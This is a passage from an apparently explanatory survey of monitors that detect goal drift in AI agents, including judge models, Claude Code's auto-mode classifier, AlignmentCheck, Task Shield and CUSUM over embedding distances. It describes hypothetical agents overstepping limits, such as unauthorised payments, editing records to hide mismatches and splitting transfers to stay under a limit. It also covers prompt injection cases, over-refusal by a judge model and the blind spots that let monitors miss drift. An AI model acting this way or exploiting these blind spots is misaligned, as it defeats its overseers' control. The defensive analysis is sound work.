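A new goal has no history, so MI9 uses the baseline of a similar goal if one exists and otherwise starts with cautious thresholds. Someone has to decide which runs belong in the baseline. If the matching agent had been correcting supplier addresses since January and those runs were included, the same corrections in March would look normal.

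In the tests, which involved no real deployment, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 1,033 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the monitoring logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% for a combination of existing monitoring tools that did not record cognitive events. Its reported false positive rate of 0.0121% is the share of alarms that were false, so it doesn't show how often MI9 would interrupt an agent that was working properly. Many of the scenarios also concerned attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning, and are of little use for studying drift without an attacker. The results illustrate what the design is meant to do, but they are weak evidence that it would work in a bank, and Wang, Singhal and colleagues call for validation in live systems.

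### Who may change the purpose

Because users can change a task midway, the reference should record when each amendment was made and by whom. *StreamVibe* (2026), a paper on agents that respond to live video, has a useful rule for revised requests: the agent should follow the latest valid intent and keep any constraints the revision did not affect. If the manager writes "check the April invoices too", the ban on payments covers those invoices as well.

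Deciding which amendments are valid is harder. Suppose the coordinator writes in its reasoning that the manager has now approved small payments. The monitor should look for a message from the manager, and if there is none, the purpose has not changed. The same applies if the approval appears in a tool result, such as the text of an invoice.

Claude Code's auto mode reduces this risk by limiting what its classifier can read. The Decoder reports that the classifier does not see tool results, so text in a file or on a web page cannot manipulate it directly. Finisky's blog post *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* reports that the software also removes everything the agent has written except its tool calls. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier that the user gave permission, but the classifier also cannot notice a change of aim in the agent's reasoning. A second monitor could read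 the reasoning for signs of drift, as long as nobody treats that reasoning as proof of authorisation.

The monitor also has to reject amendments that arrive through delegation, such as the subagent's instruction to "pay if needed". *MI9* addresses this with a table of who may delegate which permissions. Under such a table, only the manager could permit payments, whatever wording the coordinator passed on. *MI9* also sets expiry dates on delegated permissions and, by default, refuses goal changes that would move an agent into a higher risk tier.

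Another of MI9's safeguards is less convincing. When an agent declares a new goal, MI9 compares the declaration with the agent's behaviour and outside context before adopting a new baseline. But a drifted agent may behave entirely consistently with its new goal, so only the outside context can show whether anyone approved that goal.

### How one word divides two reviewers

The manager's instruction includes "never edit a supplier's record". Suppose the matching agent finds an invoice that is $640 over its order. It opens the supplier's record to look for a contact and types into the comments field, "March invoice over order, delivery note requested." In its reasoning, the agent writes that the comment will help the manager follow up.

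One reviewer marks the run as a violation because the agent added text to the record. The other marks it as compliant because she takes "edit" to mean changing existing details, and the agent changed none. Both have read the whole trace and agree on the facts, so more evidence about the agent would not resolve their disagreement over what "edit" means.

Im (2026) measured this kind of disagreement in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Im and a colleague independently judged 120 traces of customer-service agents using the same policy document. They agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in 65.0% of cases. They then met and narrowed the criterion so that only the final state had to comply, and mistakes the agent had already corrected no longer counted. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.306.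 The narrower criterion would also suit a drift monitor poorly, since an agent that drifted and then corrected itself would count as compliant.

Reviewers can agree much more often when the reference is more specific. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people judged 216 traces against a safety criterion written for each case and disagreed on only six. The traces differ from Im's in other ways, so the more specific criteria may not explain all of the difference in agreement. Models also disagree when they apply general principles. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found only moderate agreement when three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, mostly because the models interpreted the principles differently.

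Cao gives an example of such ambiguity from the airline policy, which forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows passengers to change cabin. The policy doesn't say whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight, and agents have interpreted this differently. The benchmark's maintainers later revised two tasks that depended on this clause, allowing the workaround in one and rejecting it in the other. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any future cases. In the invoice example, the manager could write "do not add, change or delete anything in a supplier's record".

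A company could look for such words before the agents start, but asking a model how ambiguous a policy is may not find them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that, on 20 policies designed to test this, models' direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the reverse order of how much disagreement each produced. Having two people judge the same few sample traces is a more direct test.

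### Asking when the text is silent

One objection is that nobody can fully specify a purpose. The manager cannot foresee every field in the accounting system, and each clarification adds words that need interpreting. The usual reply is that the monitor can pause the agent and ask for confirmation when the text doesn't settle a case.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) gives some support to this reply. In simulated shopping tasks, a separate model checked whether the product information answered the customer's stated concern and asked for confirmation if it did not. This prevented every automatic purchase based on missing or conflicting information. Under the most permissive instructions, the model asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 if it had asked before every purchase. However, the researchers had deliberately removed or altered the information,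 which made the gaps unusually easy to recognise.

The same study shows why the question should go to the person who set the purpose. Fifteen people judged how far a shopping agent could go without asking, and they agreed little (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But a simple model trained on a few dozen of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers fairly well. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect real differences in what people want, which an outside reviewer cannot settle for them.

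Confirmation also depends on the person thinking about the request before approving it. In Yan's experiment, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day that included seven actions beyond its assigned task. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent then carried out 148 unassigned actions in this group, including 133 that participants had approved when asked. If a user's approval amends the purpose, those 133 actions were authorised and a monitor should let them pass. But some participants may have approved requests without thinking about them, especially as nothing real was at stake.

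Frequent questions make that more likely. InfoQ (2026) describes "approval fatigue" among programmers who had to confirm each of Claude Code's actions, which auto mode was meant to relieve. But Claude Code still returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

The reply also depends on the monitor recognising when the written purpose doesn't cover a case. Both reviewers of the supplier's record thought it did, because each had a clear reading of "edit". A monitor that shared either reading would have given its verdict without asking the manager. If it does ask, and the manager says comments are fine, someone should add that to the written purpose so that the April run starts with it.

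## How does a language model judge reasoning against the purpose?

A judge model works from a prompt. For the March invoices, the prompt would contain the manager's instruction with any amendments, part of the trace, and a question about whether the trace agrees with the instruction. The judge model returns a verdict, and ordinary software acts on it. The developer has to decide what goes into the prompt, how to word the question, and what happens after an alarm.

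### From the trace to an alarm

A judge model can only detect faults that affect the text it is given. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with a simulated customer-service desk. Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check, so that each faulty run could be compared with its correct version. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge running on Qwen2.5 14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, read only the customer's request and that reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but flagged the correct versions just as often because the text it read was identical.

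Mohammadi therefore reports a different measure:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean twins flagged

A judge that cannot tell faulty runs from clean ones scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. The reply-only judge scored 0 on these four types. When the same model saw the whole trace and had instructions to check each step, it scored 1 and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. Under the same instructions, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest recall in the study, flagging 99% of all the faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean run, so recall alone is a misleading measure of a judge.

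The wording of the question matters too. When Mohammadi showed the 14B model every step but asked only about the reply, its score on the same four types fell to 0.69. The step-checking version often missed faults in the reply itself. Four of the planted faults were promises to the customer that the agent had no basis for making. The judge flagged one of these every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. For the invoices, a judge that checks each step against the manager's limits may therefore still miss a false statement in the final report unless the prompt also asks about the report.

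Developers often add a rubric, a list of specific signs to look for. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues that a rubric constrains the judge but still relies on it to apply the rubric correctly and consistently. Some questions also can't be answered from the trace alone. To find out whether a purchase order is really out of date, the judge would need tools to look it up, which makes each check considerably more expensive.

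The verdict can be a yes or no, or a score. With a score, the company chooses the threshold at which the software raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more drift but interrupts more proper work. If the judge reads a step before the software carries out the tool call, the software can hold the call, then return it to the agent with an explanation, ask the manager, or end the run.

Suppose the matching agent finds an invoice that is $640 over its order. It writes, "The supplier's record still shows last year's discount. If I update it, this invoice will match and I won't have to report it." It then requests a tool call to change the record. A judge that scores steps from 1 (no sign of deviation) to 5 (clear deviation) might return this verdict:

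> Observation: The agent plans to change a supplier's discount so that a $640 mismatch no longer appears in the report.
>
> Comparison: The manager asked for a report of every mismatch above $500 and ruled out edits to supplier records. No later message from the manager changes this.
>
> Score: 5

With a threshold of 4, the software would hold the call. If the agent had opened the record only to look up a contact, the score should have been 1, because the manager banned editing records but not reading them.

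### AlignmentCheck

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source safeguards that Meta uses with its own agents. One of them, AlignmentCheck, uses a judge model to check an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's goal. Meta calls AlignmentCheck experimental and designed it mainly to catch prompt injection.

After each action, the judge receives the user's goal, a shortened record of the earlier steps, and the latest action with the reasoning behind it. It does not receive tool results directly, since an attacker could plant text there to mislead the judge as well as the agent. The judge writes out its observations and reasoning, then returns true or false.

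The paper describes AlignmentCheck as reasoning over the entire trace, but the published prompt limits the verdict to the latest action and uses the earlier steps only as context. The prompt is also lenient. An action counts as aligned if it is related to the user's goal but doesn't directly serve it, or if it is unrelated but has no apparent effect. When in doubt, the judge must assume the action is aligned.

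Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on 600 simulated smartphone scenarios, half of which contained injected instructions. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, it detected over 83% of the hijacked agents, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. With Llama 3.3 70B, it detected over 80%, with a false positive rate below 4%. The smallest models raised many more false alarms.

A judge model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so its explanation is worth reading too. In one published trace, an agent is shopping for Halloween costumes when a tool result instructs it to list the user's saved apartments instead. The agent writes that the user has changed their request, and it complies. All six Llama models that judged this step flagged it, but the smallest, with one billion parameters, gave the agent's product search as its reason. That search was part of the job, and the explanation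 did not mention the apartments.

The second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with prompt injection attacks. The researchers replayed records from ten agent models and treated each run as stopped once AlignmentCheck flagged it. With Maverick as the judge, the share of successful attacks fell from 17.6% to 2.9%. The share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%, so false alarms stopped about one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded. In live use, some of those agents might have recovered from the interruption, but a replay cannot show that. The checks also take time, and in one published example, two of them took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

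Both tests involved hijacked agents, whose new goal often has little to do with the old one. An agent that drifts without an attacker usually stays much closer to its task. The matching agent that is about to update a discount, for example, is still working on the March invoices. Under AlignmentCheck's standard prompt, a judge could reasonably call the update related and let it pass. The company could add the manager's prohibitions to the prompt, but it could then no longer rely on Meta's figures for how often the judge errs.

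### Task Shield

An earlier design, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, asks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to something the user requested. A language model first extracts a list of tasks from the user's messages. It then extracts the instructions in every later message, including tool results, and scores each one against each of the user's tasks from 0 to 1. The total for an instruction e is

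C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ)

where t₁ to tₙ are the user's tasks. Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned if the total is zero or, in the general form of the algorithm, at or below a small threshold. Partial contributions count. If the user asks for a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores highly even though it books nothing.

When a tool call fails the test, Task Shield blocks it, explains the problem and reminds the agent of the user's tasks. The agent can then try again. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, this cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. The share of tasks completed rose from 50.1% to 69.8% under attack and from 69.1% to 73.2% without an attack, although Jia and colleagues ran each task only once. Task Shield and AlignmentCheck can't be ranked on these figures, because Task Shield was tested on live agents that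 could respond to its feedback, while AlignmentCheck was tested on old records from other models.

As a check for drift, Task Shield has a similar weakness to AlignmentCheck, because its sum doesn't account for what the manager prohibited. The subagent paid $2,300 to obtain a delivery note. Because the payment contributed to checking the invoice, it would have a total above zero, even though the manager never allowed it.

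### Authorisation in Claude Code's auto mode

The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode checks whether the user authorised an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For instance, a request to clean up some branches of a code repository does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. By that standard, the payment for the delivery note would count as unauthorised.

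The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If the first stage blocks an action, the second examines the same input and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%.

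The second stage also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of these, and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true combined miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a repository's history. Whether the user authorised an action is the right question to ask about drift, but these misses suggest that it is hard for a language model to answer.

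In later tests, the result depended heavily on how clear the case was. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent. Among its permission requests, the agent asked to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public.

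Harder cases produced a very different result. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the unauthorised actions. Some of these never reached the classifier, but among the kinds of action it reviews, the miss rate was still 70.3%. This account is second-hand, and a Claude model did the initial labelling, which people then verified. Still, a dispute over whether a comment counts as an edit is more like these cases than like a plainly dangerous command.

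### Showing or withholding the agent's prose

AlignmentCheck's judge reads the agent's written reasoning. Chennabasappa and colleagues argue that agents often state their intentions openly, which makes it easier to detect when their goals change. In the Halloween example, the agent claimed that the user had changed their request, which revealed that its goal had changed and why.

The same sentence could have persuaded a less careful judge that the user had changed the request. Auto mode avoids this risk by hiding the agent's prose from its classifier, along with tool results. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. The company suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. But it reports only a combined result, so the test doesn't show how much of the decline came from the prose.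 Hiding the user's messages too produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Without tool results, the classifier can't always check where the agent got its information. For example, if the matching agent tries to open supplier record 4471, the classifier can't determine whether that number came from an invoice or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding the results protects against planted instructions.

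A judge that doesn't read the prose also has to wait for a suspicious action. If the coordinator's aim changed and it then spent an hour reading files, the judge would not detect the change during that hour. But a judge that sees only actions is harder to fool when an agent's reasoning is misleading, so Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitoring complementary. For the invoices, a judge that reads the prose could alert a reviewer, while one that sees only actions decides on each payment or edit.

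### One step, a window or the whole trace

Judging each step separately gives the software a chance to stop a bad action in time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on generated records of coding agents, some of which began to do something unauthorised at a known step. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, saw the current step and the five before it. On 216 new runs, it flagged 95.4% of those with unauthorised actions and 5.6% of those without. In 89% of the rogue runs it flagged, the alarm came at the first unauthorised act or within three steps after it.

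Another monitor, a set of 847 text patterns, flagged 86% of the rogue runs but also 77.8% of the proper ones. In the rogue runs, its first alarm came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, because ordinary code happened to match a pattern. Its recall therefore overstated how well it detected misbehavior.

Felicia and colleagues also varied how much of the earlier trace GPT-4.1-mini could see. They counted how often its alarms came within those three steps:

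| What the judge saw | Alarms on time | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 52% | 58% |
| Current step and 3 before it | 56% | 60% |
| Current step and 5 before it | 59% | 62% |
| Current step and all before it | 55% | 60% |

They conclude that some context helps, but that a longer window adds irrelevant early steps that dilute the signal. But the differences are small, and the judge flagged 36.4% of the proper runs in the development set used for this test. No run was longer than 20 steps. The table therefore doesn't show that five steps is the right window for an agent that works all day.

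A judge that sees only a window of the trace can also miss gradual changes in an agent's reasoning, as in the messages that turned "never pay" into "pay if needed". It therefore needs the manager's instruction at every check. AlignmentCheck supplies the goal separately from the shortened trace. Even then, a judge with a narrow window can miss actions that are a problem only when added together. In one test case from *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), an agent sends three payments of $3,100, with harmless messages in between, instead of a single prohibited transfer of $9,500.

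A judge that reads the whole trace may still not connect those payments. Yang and colleagues extended records of a simulated bank-transfer task to more than 50,000 tokens by adding harmless email and file searches. They asked seven Claude models to rate each trace for suspicion from 1 to 5, without access to the agent's private reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, bad traces scored clearly higher on average than benign ones when the traces were short, but the difference almost disappeared above 50,000 tokens. In some of the longer traces, judges scored the benign version higher.

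Yang and colleagues improved the results by having one model read the full trace and extract the relevant facts into a ledger, and a second model judge only the ledger. For the invoices, the ledger might list every payment and every change to a supplier's record, with the agent responsible and any approval from the manager. With the ledger, the gap between bad and benign traces stayed above 1.5 points in most of the tests beyond 50,000 tokens, though the weakest model gained little on the more complex ones. Part of the improvement may have come from the instructions, because the model that compiled the ledger had separate instructions for each type of violation, while the whole-trace judge only had to look for suspicious behaviour in general.

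The ledger also prevented refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every time it had to assess short traces with split payments, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. Neutral instructions to extract facts avoided this. But the second model sometimes failed to notice anything wrong in a neutral list of payments, and it can't see facts that the first model leaves out, as happens with context compaction.

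Some judges handle long traces much better than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of up to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. A company whose agents run for hours therefore needs to test its judge on traces of that length. It could also judge each sensitive tool call before it runs and check a ledger of the whole job every hour or so.

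### Judges that share the agent's blind spots

Developers often use a judge from the same model family as the agent. Auto mode, for instance, uses one Claude model to supervise others. Models with similar training may misread a sentence in the same way. If the matching agent takes "never edit a supplier's record" to allow comments, a judge built on the same model may well accept that reading.

A model can also be too lenient when it reviews its own action in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. Models were less likely to report a risky or incorrect action when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Merely telling the judge that the action came from the same model did not produce the bias. Starting a new conversation for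 each judgement therefore helps, but it can't correct a misreading that the agent and the judge both learned in training.

A judge can still be useful when it runs on the same model as the agent. Jia and colleagues used one model for both the agent and Task Shield, and the strongest attack succeeded only about 2% of the time. The agent may have followed a planted instruction in the middle of a long task, whereas Task Shield had to answer only a narrow question about that instruction. A narrower question won't help, though, if both copies misunderstand the manager's words, such as by misinterpreting "edit" in the same way.

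One reply to this worry is to use several different models as judges, because asking one model repeatedly adds little. When Mohammadi took a majority vote of three answers from the 14B model, recall was 84.3%, compared with 85.7% for a single answer, and false alarms rose from none to one. Felicia and colleagues found more promising differences between models. OpenAI's o4-mini flagged only 0.9% of proper runs but missed 12% of rogue ones, while GPT-4.1-mini missed fewer rogue runs and raised more false alarms. The researchers suggest combining the two, but did not test whether both models miss the same runs.

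The company also has to decide what to do when judges disagree. Suppose each of two judges has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are unrelated. If either judge can flag a run, the pair catches 99% of drifted runs and flags about 2% of proper ones. If both must agree, recall falls to 81%, but the false positive rate falls to 0.01%. The more the judges make the same mistakes, the closer both rules come to the performance of a single judge.

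### When drift is rare

A judge with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs, of which 10 have drifted. A judge with 90% recall flags 9 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,990 runs. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 alarms are real, which is less than 1%.

In general, if p is the share of runs that have drifted, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

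share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Felicia and colleagues did this calculation for their judge. When 8.1% of runs went rogue, 60% of its alarms were real. If only 10 runs in 100,000 went rogue, about 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

A second review of the flagged runs can change this considerably. How much depends on whether the second judge repeats the first one's mistakes:

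| Review of the 100,000 runs | Drifted runs flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| A second judge with the same error rates and unrelated errors | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| A second judge that performs like auto mode's second stage | 8 | 47 | 15% |
| A second judge that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The third row applies Anthropic's results for single actions to whole runs, so it is only a rough guide. Auto mode's second stage uses the same model and input as the first, but it takes time to reason, and it cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. A second review can therefore be useful even without an independent judge. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking the alarms in the first row would take about 170 hours, and those in the second about three.

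None of these second reviews can catch the drifted run that the first judge missed, and each is likely to dismiss another real case. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold for flagging runs, as it does in auto mode, so that more of the drifted ones reach the second stage. The company could also give the second judge material the first didn't have, such as the manager's original messages or the accounting system's log.

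The figure of 10 drifted runs is invented for the example, and few companies will know their real number. If 1,000 of the 100,000 runs had drifted, nearly half of the single judge's alarms would be real without any second review. A company would also find it hard to show that a judge's false positive rate is low enough. For half of the alarms to be real in the original example, the single judge could flag no more than about 0.009% of proper runs. To show that the rate was that low, the company would have to test more than 30,000 proper runs with no false alarms. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but its true false positive rate could still have been as high as 3.6%. At that rate, only 55% of its alarms would be real even if one run in 20 were faulty.

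A judge that checks every action also has many chances to be wrong in each run. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that took 200 harmless actions that needed review would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors were independent. That would be intolerable if every alarm ended the run. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and can try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The company with the invoices could do the same for routine tool calls and hold only payments and record changes for the manager to review.

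## Can drift be measured as a distance or a change in pattern?

Each check by a judge model requires another language model call, and two judge models can give different verdicts on the same step. Some monitors use arithmetic instead. They either measure how far the wording of each reasoning step is from the approved purpose, or ignore the wording and look for patterns in the agent's actions.

### Turning text into a distance

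To calculate a distance, the monitor first needs each text as numbers. An embedding model reads a text and returns a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The monitor then compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If embeddings had only two numbers, a purpose at (3, 4) and a reasoning step at (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. The distance of step t from the purpose is

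d_t = 1 − cos(purpose, step t)

which is 0.04 in this example.

What counts as a large distance depends on the embedding model. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested several popular models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs that people considered almost unrelated, most models gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but one family gave 0.6 to 1. A company therefore has to measure the normal distance on its own proper runs, and again if it changes the embedding model.

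### Adding up small changes

An agent can drift a long way without taking a large step. Suppose that proper steps in the invoice job average a distance of 0.20, and the company sets an alarm for any step that reaches 0.40. Over six steps, the coordinator's reasoning moves from reporting mismatches to explaining them, then to making them disappear. The distances are 0.22, 0.24, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.38, so the alarm never sounds.

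The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a rule from 1954 that adds up such small excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + d_t − m − k)

Here m is the normal distance and k is the slack, an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at 0 and can't go below it, so a long stretch of good behaviour can't offset later drift. With m = 0.20 and k = 0.05, distances above 0.25 raise the sum and distances below 0.25 lower it. The company sets the alarm level at 0.30.

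| Step | Distance | Distance minus 0.25 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The sum passes 0.30 at step six, and the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor can also estimate when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect attacks hidden in prompts, uses the last point where the sum was zero as its estimate. Here that is step two, so a reviewer could start reading at step three.

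A lower alarm level catches drift sooner but produces more false alarms, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes about the same rule. The slack also means that an agent whose distance settles at 0.24 will never set off the alarm, however long it runs.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM and four similar rules on 100-turn conversations. The models had to keep track of things like budgets and stock levels, and every turn had one correct answer. The rules monitored accuracy and several measures of reply quality, not embedding distance, but some of the difficulties would also apply to distance.

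The rules needed a normal period to measure from, which was difficult to establish. When the models had the full conversation in their prompt, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within roughly 20 turns, before there was enough data to define what was normal. Some signals also moved in a misleading direction. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while its accuracy collapsed. The model had become consistently wrong, so a monitor designed to detect erratic answers would have missed the decline.

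A single conversation also contained too little data. In simulations, the rules caught 80% of changes within 33 turns only if accuracy dropped by about 0.5. Pooling six conversations reduced the detectable drop to 0.2, and pooling 18 reduced it to 0.1. Right-or-wrong answers are a noisy signal, so a distance measure might need less data. But pooling would do little for the company with the invoices, which wants to stop one coordinator during one run.

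### Reversed meanings and small edits

Even a well-tuned CUSUM can miss a complete change in meaning if the distances it receives are small. "Pay the supplier" and "do not pay the supplier" share most of their words and are about the same topic, so their embeddings can be close together. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the way embedding models learn to represent words, which is based on the words that usually appear around them. A sentence and its negation appear in nearly the same contexts.

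Cao gives an example in which nine embedding models were used to compare the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. The similarity scores were between 0.82 and 0.95 for the paraphrase and between 0.93 and 0.97 for the negation. The negation scored higher with eight of the models, and the two scores were equal with the ninth. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed only by the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one of them was negated.

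These examples make embeddings look worse than they are on average. In Cao's data set, when people rated two sentences as very similar, the models placed them closer together than a sentence and its negation 77% of the time. When people rated the pair as only roughly similar, the negation was closer about half the time. The second result is more relevant to monitoring, because an agent's reasoning seldom closely paraphrases its instructions.

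Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a drift guard from a working agent system. The guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the distance between them exceeds 0.4. It flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and none of the 15 faithful ones. One of the 56 changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, yet the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608.

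A lower limit would not have solved the problem. Frias measured how well distance separated bad rewrites from faithful ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the edit weakened "must" to "should", distance scored 0.000 on one set of texts and 0.125 on another, so these edits nearly always moved the embedding less than a faithful rewrite did. Distance did almost as badly on changes to quantities and was close to chance on negation. In the invoice example, "never pay anything" became "avoid paying", which weakens an obligation in the same way, and raising the manager's threshold from $500 to $5,000 would change a quantity.

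Reversing an instruction usually takes one or two words, while restating it faithfully replaces most of its words. To separate changes in meaning from changes in wording, Frias built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original. The two best embedding models distinguished them fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90, so embeddings contain some information about reversal. But when Frias put one of these models into the drift guard, the guard did no better than chance on ordinary rewrites, where the number of changed words varies. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind, and only one person labelled them.

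Cao improved how embeddings handle negation by giving more weight to the numbers that respond to it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* improved it through further training on synthetic examples. Either method might help a drift monitor, but a company would need to test it on its own instructions, including versions with weakened obligations and changed amounts.

### Proper work that looks distant

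Measuring distance can also trigger an alarm over legitimate work. Suppose a delivery note that the matching agent needs arrives as a poor scan, and the agent spends three steps working out how to read it. Its reasoning is about image resolution and character recognition, and each step has a distance of 0.36. None reaches the single-step limit of 0.40, but together they add 0.33 to the cumulative sum, which sets off the alarm.

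An unauthorised action may lie close to the purpose because the agent takes it to get the job done. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), three judge models examined 600 runs in which an agent had exceeded its authority, and labelled the first unauthorised action as helpful to the task in 97.4% of cases. The paper treats this result as exploratory because no people checked the labels. The matching agent's plan to update a supplier's discount would be an unauthorised but helpful action, and it mentions suppliers, invoices and mismatches, just as the manager's instruction does.

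The choice of reference text matters too. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that uses example sentences of good and bad behaviour. Its score is the similarity to the three closest good examples minus the similarity to the three closest bad ones. When the examples were general maxims such as "verify before claiming done", the AUROC was 0.51, about chance. Rewriting them as concrete first-person sentences, such as "I see systemctl active and assume deploy succeeded", raised it to 0.79. After further changes, the monitor reached 0.83 on real coding sessions that a separate language model had labelled.

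The monitor embeds users' messages instead of the agent's reasoning, so these figures don't show how well it would detect drift in a chain of thought. They suggest that "never pay anything" would be a poor reference sentence. A better one might be "I pay the overdue bill so that the supplier will send the delivery note", but the company would have to foresee that particular failure to write it.

A developer can at least check that a deviation score depends on the assigned task. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) pairs the unchanged record of a proper run with a different task from the same benchmark, which should raise the score. With the paper's monitor it usually did, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.998 on 24 to 30 pairs from each of three benchmarks. This test is fairly easy because the substituted task is a different job. In the invoice example, a developer could also replace "never pay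 anything" with "pay anything that is overdue", which should substantially change the score for a run that includes a payment.

Embeddings were also weak at detecting a different kind of failure, confident wrong answers. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports three comparisons in which text embeddings had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.67, while signals from inside the model had 0.73 to 0.81. In a fourth, the text embedding did slightly better, with 0.67 against 0.63. A company that rents its agents has no access to those internal signals.

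### The golden path

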